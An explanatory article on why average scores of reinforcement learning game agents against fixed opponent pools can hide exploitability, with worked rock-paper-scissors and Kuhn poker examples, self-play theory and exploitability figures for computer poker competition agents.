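# Whether average scores against fixed opponents hide exploitable weaknesses in reinforcement learning agents

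## Scores against fixed opponents, and exploitability

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions training makes the rewarded actions more likely. Researchers have trained agents this way for games such as Go, poker and StarCraft, and they usually report an agent's quality as its average result over many matches against a fixed list of opponents. Game theory provides another measure, the worst result that any possible opponent could inflict. An agent can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. A fairly large literature examines how often this happens with real agents and which tests would reveal it. Most of that literature is written for readers who already know a handful of definitions.

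A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely used software library of games and learning algorithms, defines a policy as a map from each situation the player can tell apart to a probability distribution over the actions available there. A policy may therefore randomise. For example, with a particular hand and history of bets, a poker policy might call 70% of the time and fold 30% of the time. A frozen policy is one that no longer learns. The return is the sum of the rewards over one game. In most board and card games, every reward is zero until the end, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or each player's reward is the number of chips they won or lost. Because luck and randomised play make single games noisy, experimenters are interested in the expected return, which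 they estimate by averaging over many games.

When an agent acts alone, such as when steering a simulated robot to a target, its policy and the environment determine its expected return. In a game with several players, the return also depends on the other players' policies, which Lanctot and colleagues regard as the main difficulty of the multi-agent case. In a two-player game, $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the expected return of player 1 when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. This return is not defined for $\pi_1$ alone, so anyone who wants a single number for an agent has to choose what to use for $\pi_2$, and much of the disagreement about evaluation is about that choice.

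### Opponent pools and how they become one number

Evaluators commonly use an opponent pool, a fixed set of opponents that every agent under test faces. The easiest opponents to include are scripted bots. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on arcade fighting games such as Street Fighter, uses the games' built-in computer-controlled characters, at adjustable difficulty. Such opponents are repeatable and easy to share, but they tend to repeat the same patterns of play. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) warn that scoring candidates against static opponents risks fitting them to those opponents' particular flaws. Their procedure starts with standard bots and from time to time makes the current best candidate the next fixed opponent.

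Fixed opponents can also be earlier versions of the agent itself. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated humanoids to play tag and saves a copy, or checkpoint, at intervals. Each checkpoint then plays 4,096 games, divided evenly among all the earlier ones. Other papers use different agents or people as opponents. *BluffJAX* (2026) uses a single pre-trained agent as the benchmark opponent for every algorithm it compares in two-player Texas hold'em. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rated games against human players of an online strategy game and matches against earlier bots.

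The simplest summary is the pool average. For opponents $o_1, \dots, o_m$ with equal weight it is

$$A(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} u(\pi, o_j),$$

where $u$ may be points per game or a win rate. Points keep the margin of victory, which matters in poker, while a win rate discards it. Win rates also need a rule for draws, and a frequent one counts a draw as half a win.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, look different but rest on the same match results. Each agent $i$ gets a rating $\theta_i$, and the model predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

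$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\theta_j - \theta_i)/400}},$$

as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) sets out. A lead of 400 points thus corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. With only one opponent the rating is a win rate in other units. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes a baseline agent at 1,000 and converts each win rate against it into a rating, and since the conversion preserves order, it changes nothing in the ranking.

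When there are many opponents, an agent's rating depends on which ones are in the pool. The same paper mentions preliminary experiments in which the ratings of unchanged agents moved considerably when the set of agents around them changed. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) gives a simple example, a rock-paper-scissors tournament in which a player that always chooses rock rises in the rankings when more players that choose scissors join. Holding the opponents' ratings constant removes this drift, but an agent's rating still depends on which opponents it faces. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) uses constant opponent ratings in a competition where AI agents repeatedly revise game-playing programs. It also returns the result against each opponent separately, which preserves information that the rating omits.

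Elo also cannot express non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, because it gives each agent a single number and its formula always makes the higher-rated agent the favourite. Hogg and colleagues describe their ratings as measuring strength relative to earlier checkpoints only, and they do not treat a flat rating curve as proof that the agents' behaviour has stopped changing.

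### What a player can guarantee

The alternative is to score the agent against the opponent that is worst for it. This is simplest in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so $u_1 + u_2 = 0$. Chess scored as 1, ½ and 0 is constant-sum because the two players' scores always add up to 1, and subtracting ½ from each score makes it zero-sum.

Suppose that player 1 must announce a policy, including its probabilities though not the outcome of any dice, and that player 2 then picks whatever reply hurts most. The most that player 1 can secure on these terms is the game value, $v_1^*$. The minimax theorem states that the order of announcement makes no difference:

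$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; v_1^*.$$

A best response to a fixed policy is a policy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, even one that knows the policy in full. This guarantee does not hold in games with three or more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, because a player using an equilibrium policy can then score less if the others depart from theirs.

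Exploitability is the shortfall from that guarantee:

$$\varepsilon_1(\pi_1) = v_1^* - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

Exploitability cannot be negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy guarantees the game value. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses an equivalent definition from the opponent's side, the best response's payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where neither seat has an advantage, the game value is 0 and exploitability is the best response's average winnings.

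NashConv is a closely related quantity that applies to a whole set of policies $\pi$. Each player $i$ has some incentive to deviate, $\delta_i(\pi)$, which is what it would gain by switching to a best response while the rest stay put, and NashConv adds these up:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi), \qquad \delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi).$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of every player except $i$. In a two-player zero-sum game, $u_1(\pi)$ and $u_2(\pi)$ cancel, leaving the sum of what a best responder would win against each policy, which equals $\varepsilon_1(\pi_1) + \varepsilon_2(\pi_2)$. The cancellation is useful in practice because NashConv does not require the game value. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximate Exploitability* that finding this value is in general as hard as solving the game.

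Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree. This is easy for Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, and according to Timbers and colleagues barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. It is infeasible for Go, which has about $10^{170}$. This explains why evaluations in games with hidden information, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them, use exact exploitability for games of moderate size and head-to-head results between particular agents for large ones.

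Exploitability can also be estimated by training an opponent against the agent. Once the agent's policy is frozen, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent task for the opponent, and any reinforcement learning method can be applied to it. The trained opponent is called the exploiter, and the frozen agent is called the victim. Apart from sampling error, the exploiter's success gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a better-trained exploiter might have scored higher.

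### An exploitable agent at the top of the table

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors, scoring +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it chooses scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) lists a bot with exactly this policy among 43 old tournament programs.

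The agent averages −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4 per round against an opponent that always plays rock, because its scissors lose and its paper wins. Against always-paper, its scissors win and its rock loses, for an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. Against always-scissors, its rock wins as often as its paper loses, so it averages 0.

No opponent can do better than the best of these three. An opponent that mixes its moves gets a weighted average of what the single moves would get, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Remembering past rounds does not help either, since the agent's choice never depends on them. Always-rock is therefore a best response. The game value is 0 by symmetry, so the agent's exploitability is 0.4.

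The agent next plays a pool of ten bots, of which one always plays rock, eight always play paper and one always plays scissors. Its average score is (−0.4 + 8 × 0.4 + 0) / 10 = +0.28. The uniform player, which chooses each move a third of the time, averages 0 against every opponent. A third agent always plays scissors, and no policy scores higher on this pool.

| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Pool average | Exploitability |
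|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | +0.70 | 1 |
| 60% scissors, 20% rock, 20% paper | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.28 | 0.4 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pool average ranks the three agents in the reverse order of their safety. An agent trained to maximise it would drift towards always-scissors, which loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern and plays rock. The 60/20/20 agent's score of +0.28 also depends largely on the mix of bots in the pool. The agent earns 0.4 times the share of paper bots minus 0.4 times the share of rock bots, so it would have scored −0.28 in a pool with eight rock bots and one paper bot. In the actual pool, the separate results at least show the loss to the rock bot. Without that bot, the average would rise to about +0.36 and none of the results would show the weakness.

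### The same weakness in different units

Papers define exploitability differently, and the differences are large enough to mislead. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) and *Easy as ABCs* (2024) define it as the sum over both players. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, report this sum as NashConv and note that it is called exploitability in the two-player literature. *OpenSpiel* and *Approximate Exploitability* divide the sum by the number of players, and *StratFormer* (2026) halves OpenSpiel's NashConv to get a figure per player. The mean is what a best responder would win per game if it played each seat half the time.

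Units also vary. Poker papers may use thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which tries to reproduce earlier results, has to convert between all of these units before comparing results. In games that end only in a win, a loss or a draw, authors often report the exploiter's win rate instead. The conversions for the rock-paper-scissors agents are as follows.

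| How the weakness is written | 60/20/20 agent | Uniform player |
|---|---|---|
| Points per round, one policy | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum over both seats, agent against its own copy | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mean over both seats | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mean over both seats, scoring 1, ½ and 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Points per match of 1,000 rounds | 400 | 0 |
| Best response's win rate, draws not counted as wins | 60% | 33% |
| Best response's win rate, draws counted as half | 70% | 50% |

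In the last two rows, a player with no weakness would show even odds, not zero, if the game is symmetric and draws count as half. A trained exploiter's win rate also depends on how good the exploiter was. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "practical exploitability" for the result of an exploiter trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, against the frozen policy. Two such results are comparable only if the exploiters had similar methods and amounts of training.

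### Two questions

The pool average measures how well the agent does against the opponents it is likely to meet, provided the pool resembles them. Exploitability measures how badly an opponent could make it do. In their rock-paper-scissors paper, Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither measure is generally enough by itself. The uniform player shows why low exploitability is not enough, since it cannot lose on average but also wins nothing on average against an opponent that plays rock a thousand times in a row. Which measure matters more depends a good deal on who chooses the opponents. If they come from a known population and do not target the agent, the average is a fair forecast of its results. An opponent who can study the agent before deciding how to play has no reason to resemble the pool.

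## Why an average says little about the worst opponent

A pool contains only a few of the policies that an opponent could play. For an agent $\pi$ and a pool $o_1, \dots, o_m$, this means that

$$\min_{\text{all } \sigma} u(\pi,\sigma) \;\le\; \min_{j} u(\pi,o_j) \;\le\; A(\pi).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the pool's members are themselves possible opponents, so the minimum over all opponents cannot be higher than the minimum over the pool. The right-hand one holds because an average is never below its smallest term. Subtracting everything from the game value $v^*$ gives a statement about exploitability:

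$$\varepsilon(\pi) \;\ge\; v^* - \min_j u(\pi,o_j) \;\ge\; v^* - A(\pi).$$

Pool results can therefore prove that an agent is exploitable, but not that it is safe. In a symmetric game with value 0, an agent that averages −0.3 against a single pool member has an exploitability of at least 0.3, however well it does against the rest. If it averages +0.3 against every member, the inequality only shows that its exploitability is at least −0.3, which was already certain because exploitability is never negative. In a large pool, the lowest of many noisy averages is low partly by chance, so an evaluator should replay the worst pairing with fresh games before treating it as proof.

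### A rare opening

Suppose an agent loses every game in which its opponent plays a particular opening and wins all its other games. If the pool's members play that opening in 1 game in 10,000, the agent's true win rate against the pool is 99.99%, which would be an Elo lead of about 1,600 points if the pool were a single opponent. But an opponent that always plays the opening beats the agent every time, so by exploitability alone, the agent is as bad as one that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues make the same point about a strong chess program that loses to one clever line, and suggest also looking at how much training an exploiter needs to find such a line.

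A test of $n$ independent games misses the opening with probability $(1 - 0.0001)^n$. For 10,000 games this is 0.37, so the agent finishes more than a third of such tests with a perfect record. An evaluator would need about 30,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing the opening at least once, and a single loss would hardly change the score.

Playing more games gives a more precise estimate, but only of the average against this mix of opponents. The standard error is about 0.01 percentage points after 10,000 games and 0.001 after a million, and in both cases the estimate stays near 99.99% rather than moving towards 0%. The million games would include about 100 losses that all begin with the same moves, so someone who read the lost games could find the weakness, but the win rate would not show it. If no opponent in the pool ever played that opening, the game records would not contain it either.

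The problem also occurs in trained agents. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that showing a failure rate to be below $\epsilon$ takes at least $1/\epsilon$ test episodes, and they measured how many episodes it took to find a failure in agents that act alone. In one task, the agent had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a randomly drawn starting pose. Across five agents, random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing a fall would require about 330,000 episodes, more than the 300,000 used to train the agent. Uesato and colleagues then trained a predictor of failure on data from earlier, less stable versions of the agent, and started their tests from the poses it rated as riskiest. This reduced the median search to 33 episodes. In a simulated driving task, the same method reduced it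 from 1,000 episodes to 5. The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed.

Starting poses in the humanoid task are random, so a rare failure stays rare as long as the distribution of poses stays the same. But opponents in a game choose their openings, so how often the pool plays an opening cannot be used to predict how often the next opponent will.

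### When pool results carry over to a new opponent

A new opponent that plays each full game as a randomly chosen pool member cannot push the agent's expected result below the pool minimum, which is the agent's worst expected result against any single member. If the opponent chooses $o_j$ with probability $q_j$, the agent's expected result is $\sum_j q_j\,u(\pi,o_j)$, and a weighted average cannot fall below its smallest term. The result can still fall below the pool average, because the opponent can always choose the member that does best against the agent.

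This guarantee holds only if the opponent plays the same pool member's strategy for the whole game. Suppose one pool member opens aggressively but plays endgames badly, another opens quietly but plays endgames well, and the agent beats both. An opponent that combines the aggressive opening with the good endgame can reach positions that never came up in testing, and the agent may lose from all of them.

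Another guarantee applies when the new opponent leads to nearly the same games as the pool. Let $P$ be the probability distribution over complete games when the agent plays the pool, and $Q$ the distribution when it plays the new opponent. The total variation distance $\delta$ between them is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any event, such as "the game begins with this opening". The expected results then satisfy

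$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_Q[u] - \mathbb{E}_P[u]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \delta\,(u_{\max} - u_{\min}).$$

The two distributions share $1-\delta$ of their probability, so the average payoff can differ between them by at most $\delta$ times the range of payoffs. With wins worth 1, losses worth 0 and $\delta = 0.05$, a win rate of 90% against the pool cannot drop below 85%. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives a similar bound for games in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma < 1$. In those games, the value changes by at most the distance between the two patterns of play divided by $1-\gamma$.

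An opponent built to beat the agent will usually meet neither condition, because it gains by steering the game to positions that the pool rarely reaches. In the rare-opening example, the pool plays the opening with probability 0.0001 and the exploiter plays it with probability 1, so $\delta$ is at least 0.9999. The bound then allows the win rate to fall by 99.99 percentage points, and it falls by exactly that amount. An evaluator also cannot measure $\delta$ for an opponent that does not exist yet, so testing against the pool does not establish that the bound is small.

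The remaining possibility is that the test covers every situation the agent could face. Bergerault and colleagues show how much coverage matters in a related problem, where a program learns to play by copying records of experts who are playing a Nash equilibrium. If the experts visit every state of the game and the program reproduces the frequency of every action in every state, then the program also plays an equilibrium. But the records don't determine what the program does in states the experts never visit, so it can match the recorded play perfectly and still be highly exploitable. In the worst case, what a player could gain by deviating grows in proportion to the effective length of the game.

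Two agents that behave identically in every position that arises against a benchmark's opponents will get identical scores, even if one would play far worse than the other in the remaining positions. A benchmark also needs to cover more than good play. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) study how to learn an equilibrium from a fixed set of recorded data. Data that covers a single good strategy can be enough when there is only one agent, but they prove that in a two-player zero-sum game the data must also cover what happens when either player alone departs from the equilibrium.

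Even with full coverage, a high average would not guarantee a good result against the worst opponent. The evaluator would, however, have the data to work out the worst case separately, as the 100 lost games allow in the opening example. In a game as large as Go, no pool comes close to full coverage.

### What averaging cancels out

Even when the pool does contain an opponent that beats the agent, averaging can hide it. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain this by splitting a game into two parts. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the result of agent $v$ against agent $w$, positive when $v$ has the upper hand, so that $\phi(w,v) = -\phi(v,w)$. They call a game transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and each result is simply the difference in ratings, $f(v) - f(w)$. They call it cyclic if every agent's results average zero over the population,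 so that wins against some agents always come with losses against others. Their theorem is that every symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of the two:

$$\phi(v,w) \;=\; \underbrace{f(v) - f(w)}_{\text{transitive}} \;+\; \underbrace{\psi(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic}}, \qquad f(v) = \operatorname*{avg}_{w}\,\phi(v,w), \qquad \operatorname*{avg}_{w}\,\psi(v,w) = 0.$$

The rating $f(v)$ in this formula is the agent's average result against the population. If that population is also the opponent pool, the pool average captures all of the transitive part and none of the cyclic part.

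The table shows the effect in an example with three agents. Each row gives one agent's results, and its average includes a draw against a copy of itself.

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

A has the highest average and C the lowest, yet C beats A. Based on the ratings alone, A should beat C by 0.4. It loses by 0.2 instead, so the cyclic part of that pairing is −0.6. Each agent has a cyclic part of +0.6 against one rival and −0.6 against the other, and these cancel in its average. The split between ratings and cyclic parts depends on which agents are in the population, as an Elo rating does.

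Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a game with no transitive part, which they call the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and $\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$. When the population is spread evenly over the disc, every agent averages 0. If the disc has radius 1, the worst loss for an agent at distance $r$ from the centre is $r$, against an opponent on the rim a quarter-turn away. Agents with identical averages therefore range in exploitability from 0 at the centre to 1 at the rim.

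Examining every pairing separately would reveal a cycle like the one between A, B and C, but only if all its members are in the pool. An evaluator who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that looks dominated could always be part of a cycle that the evaluator has only partly seen, and that evaluators cannot draw strong conclusions about unseen agents from a finite population without further assumptions about the game.

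### The argument from self-play

These examples are artificial, and there is reason to expect agents trained by self-play to be harder to exploit. The training opponent improves along with the agent, so it tends to find any weakness that is easy to exploit, and the agent then learns to avoid it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe this as a natural hope and note that idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

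The best-known idealised form of self-play is fictitious play, from the 1950s. At each step, each player computes a best response to its opponent's average play so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a generalised version with similar guarantees that allows approximate best responses, which makes it more suitable for machine learning.

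The result depends on conditions that ordinary training does not meet. The guarantee is for the average of all the policies so far, but developers commonly release the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a best response to the opponent's past play is usually a single move. The latest policy then repeats that move and has an exploitability of 1, even as the average approaches the uniform player. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that fictitious play and double oracle can both converge slowly. Double oracle is a related method in which each new policy is a best response to the equilibrium among the policies found so far.

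The simplest form of self-play trains an agent against its current version. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this assumes transitivity, meaning that a version which beats its predecessor also beats the versions before that. Training can instead go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, where each version beats the last but no version is less exploitable than the first. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* adds that policy gradient methods, which directly adjust action probabilities, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically under this kind of training.

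Sources disagree about whether self-play converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games such as chess and Go, where both players see everything. *Reinforcement Learning* says that it provably does. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) is more qualified. It says that if players repeatedly switch to a best response to their opponent's last policy, they reach an equilibrium if their policies stop changing, but the policies may never stop changing, even with perfect information. The counterexample needs a player whose best responses are never "subgame perfect", meaning that they always include bad moves in some positions. A best response can include such moves only in positions that the current opponent's play does not lead to. The coverage problem therefore also arises during training. A convergence proof for these games has to assume sound play in positions that neither player currently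 visits, and an agent that learns only from its own games gets no direct practice in them.

### The argument from rising skill

Cycles may also matter less among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling at that level. Policies that try to lose are at the bottom. In the middle, many styles of play counter one another, and near the top there are fewer styles and skill decides most games. If this is right, the averages of strong agents should mostly agree with their head-to-head results, and a weak player should rarely beat a strong one.

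Czarnecki and colleagues prove that enormous cycles exist, but not that they shrink among the strongest policies. In their proof, players use their early moves as a code. In Go, each player can transmit about 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board, while both a win and a loss remain possible. Each policy encodes its identity in these moves, decodes its opponent's, and then wins or deliberately loses according to a table fixed in advance. Because the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can include a cycle of $2^{1000}$ policies. People who want to win are unlikely to play this way, and the paper places such policies in the wide middle of its spinning-top shape.

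"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" provides experimental evidence that cycling decreases among the strongest agents. For each board game, it generated about 1,000 agents from standard search programs by varying the search depth and the random seed, and included agents that tried to lose. It measured cycling by sorting the agents into groups. The first group contains every agent used in a Nash equilibrium of the table of results, the next contains those used in an equilibrium of the remaining agents, and so on. A large group means that a player at that level needs many styles to avoid exploitation. In the real-world games tested, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, the groups were largest at middling skill and smaller towards both ends. This pattern does not hold in every competitive game. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several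 fields, the groups kept growing with strength, and a three-card version of poker seemed to behave the same way.

Applying these findings to a strong agent on a full-sized board requires two further assumptions. The first is that the sample represents the policies an attacker might find, but none of the search programs had trained against a particular opponent. The StarCraft data did include agents trained as exploiters, but they came from the population used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft program. Czarnecki and colleagues describe this sample as heavily skewed and more informative about AlphaStar than about the game. The second assumption is that the agent is near the true top of the game, and being stronger than any human does not establish that.

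A more basic difficulty is that the ordering ranks groups, not individual agents. A higher group, with its members mixed in the right proportions, at least breaks even against a lower one, but one of its members can still lose to an agent from the lower group. A frozen agent is one policy, so there may be no other members to offset its losses. Even on the 3×3 board, the strongest group of Go agents contained more than one style. On the full-sized board, Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but lose to amateurs. Since KataGo beats amateurs, this is a cycle at a level of skill where cycles should have become rare.

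## Poker and other games where exploitability can be computed

A computer can find the exact best response to an agent in smaller games and in one version of poker that professionals play, although nobody can do this for KataGo. The amount the best response wins does not depend on how good an attacker someone managed to train, and for several agents it can be compared with their match results.

### A best response worked by hand

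Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced in 1950, has a deck of three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second folds or calls. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet one chip, and the first player then folds or calls any bet. The player with the higher card wins 1 chip from the other if both check, and 2 chips if a bet is called. A player who folds loses 1 chip.

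An equilibrium player in the second seat guarantees itself an average of at least 1/18 chip a hand, and it has to bluff to do so. With the king, it always bets or calls. With the queen, it never bets, and it calls a bet a third of the time. With the jack, it folds to a bet but bluffs a third of the time after a check.

Suppose a more cautious agent takes the second seat and bets and calls only with the king. Its benchmark opponent always checks and then calls any bet. With the king, the agent bets and wins 2 chips. With the queen, it checks and averages 0, because the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. With the jack, it checks and loses 1. Its average is (2 + 0 − 1)/3 = 1/3 chip a hand.

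The equilibrium player gets the same results with the king and queen. With the jack, it loses 2 when it bluffs and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of −(1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1) = −4/3. Overall it earns (2 + 0 − 4/3)/3 = 2/9, so the cautious agent scores higher on the benchmark. No strategy for the second player can earn more than 1/3 from this opponent, because bluffing someone who always calls only loses chips.

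Finding the first player's best response to the cautious agent starts with the last decision, which is whether to call after checking and facing a bet. The agent bets only with the king, so the first player should fold and lose 1 chip rather than call and lose 2. The next step is to compare betting with checking for each card.

- **Jack.** The agent has the queen or the king with equal probability. If the first player bets, the queen folds and the king calls, for an average of (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2. If the first player checks, it loses 1 chip to either card. It should bluff.
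- **Queen.** A bet makes the jack fold and the king call, for −1/2 again. A check wins 1 from the jack and loses 1 to the king, for an average of 0. It should check.
- **King.** The jack and the queen both fold to a bet and both check after a check, so the first player wins 1 chip whatever it does.

The best response therefore wins (−1/2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/6 chip a hand. The agent loses 1/6 where an equilibrium player would win at least 1/18, so the agent's exploitability is 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9.

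Suppose the first player checks with the queen and the equilibrium player bets. The equilibrium player always bets with the king here but bets with the jack only a third of the time, so three bets in four come from the king. Calling therefore averages 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as folding. The table gives the first player's average result for each opening action, followed by that player's best play.

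| First player's card | Bet against cautious agent | Check against cautious agent | Bet against equilibrium player | Check against equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| King | +1 | +1 | +7/6 | +7/6 |

Taking the better action with each card gives +1/6 against the cautious agent and (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18 against the equilibrium player.

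Adding an equilibrium first player to the benchmark would not reveal the cautious agent's weakness. One such player always checks first, then calls a bet every time with the king, a third of the time with the queen and never with the jack. Against it, the cautious agent averages 7/6 with the king, 0 with the queen and −1 with the jack, for an overall average of 1/18 a hand, the full value of the game. The agent has the same overall average against every other equilibrium policy for the first player. An opponent can hold the agent below 1/18 only by leaving equilibrium play, either bluffing more often with the jack or folding the queen more often to the agent's bets. If the player described above never called with the queen, the agent would average 0.

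### How the calculation grows

The same procedure works for any finite two-player game in which players remember what they have seen. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) describe it in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* as a walk through the game tree from the best responder's point of view. At each ending, the program multiplies the payoff of every possible hidden situation by the probability that chance and the frozen opponent would lead there, and adds up the products. It then works back towards the start. Where the best responder moves, the program keeps the action with the highest value. Where the opponent or chance moves, it adds up the values of the branches, which already include their probabilities. The value at the start is the best response's expected winnings, and a second walk calculates them for the other seat.

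The responder has to choose one action for a whole information set, meaning all the situations it cannot tell apart. If it could choose separately for each hidden card, the calculation would produce an opponent that can see the hidden cards. The method also avoids comparing whole policies. Even in Kuhn poker, the first player has six information sets with two actions each, so it has 64 deterministic policies.

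Each walk of the game tree visits every state only once, but the number of states grows quickly in larger games. Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, count 55 nodes in the tree for Kuhn poker and 9,451 in the tree for Leduc hold'em. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bets have fixed sizes, has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states. According to Johanson and colleagues, a single pass would take ten years at three billion states per second.

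They reduced this to about a day with four changes. Their program walks a smaller tree that contains only what an outside observer would see, such as the bets and the shared cards, and handles all of a player's possible hands together. Up to 1,326 hands can then share one look-up of the opponent's probabilities, which they estimate made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting the hands by strength made it 7.7 times faster to work out who wins at the end. Treating suits as interchangeable wherever the agent also does shrank the tree by a factor of 21.5. Finally, they split the remaining work into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which would take 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

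More recently, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* released fast, exact exploitability calculations for five other games. These games include Dark Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a small board without seeing each other's pieces. In the "abrupt" version, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. OpenSpiel's general-purpose routine ran out of memory on this game, even with 256 gigabytes.

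| Game | States | Information sets, both players | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 55 | 12 | By hand |
| Leduc hold'em | 9,451 | 936 | 30 microseconds |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 board | 29 billion | 27 million | 47 seconds |
| Two-player limit Texas hold'em | $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ | About $10^{14}$ | 76 processor-days |
| Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Larger still | About $10^{160}$ | Infeasible |

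### The poker competition agents

Before 2011, nobody had measured the worst case of a serious limit hold'em program. Researchers judged progress mainly through the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where programs play one another. With the developers' cooperation, Johanson and colleagues computed the exact exploitability of seven agents from the 2010 competition. The table compares each agent's exploitability with its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked agent. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per game, and the ± gives a 95% confidence interval.

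| Agent | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

The competition's top-ranked agent ranks fourth of the seven by exploitability. The two Hyperborean agents lost to it narrowly but were less than half as exploitable. On the scale used for these figures, strong human professionals aim to win at least 50, and an agent that folds every hand loses 750.

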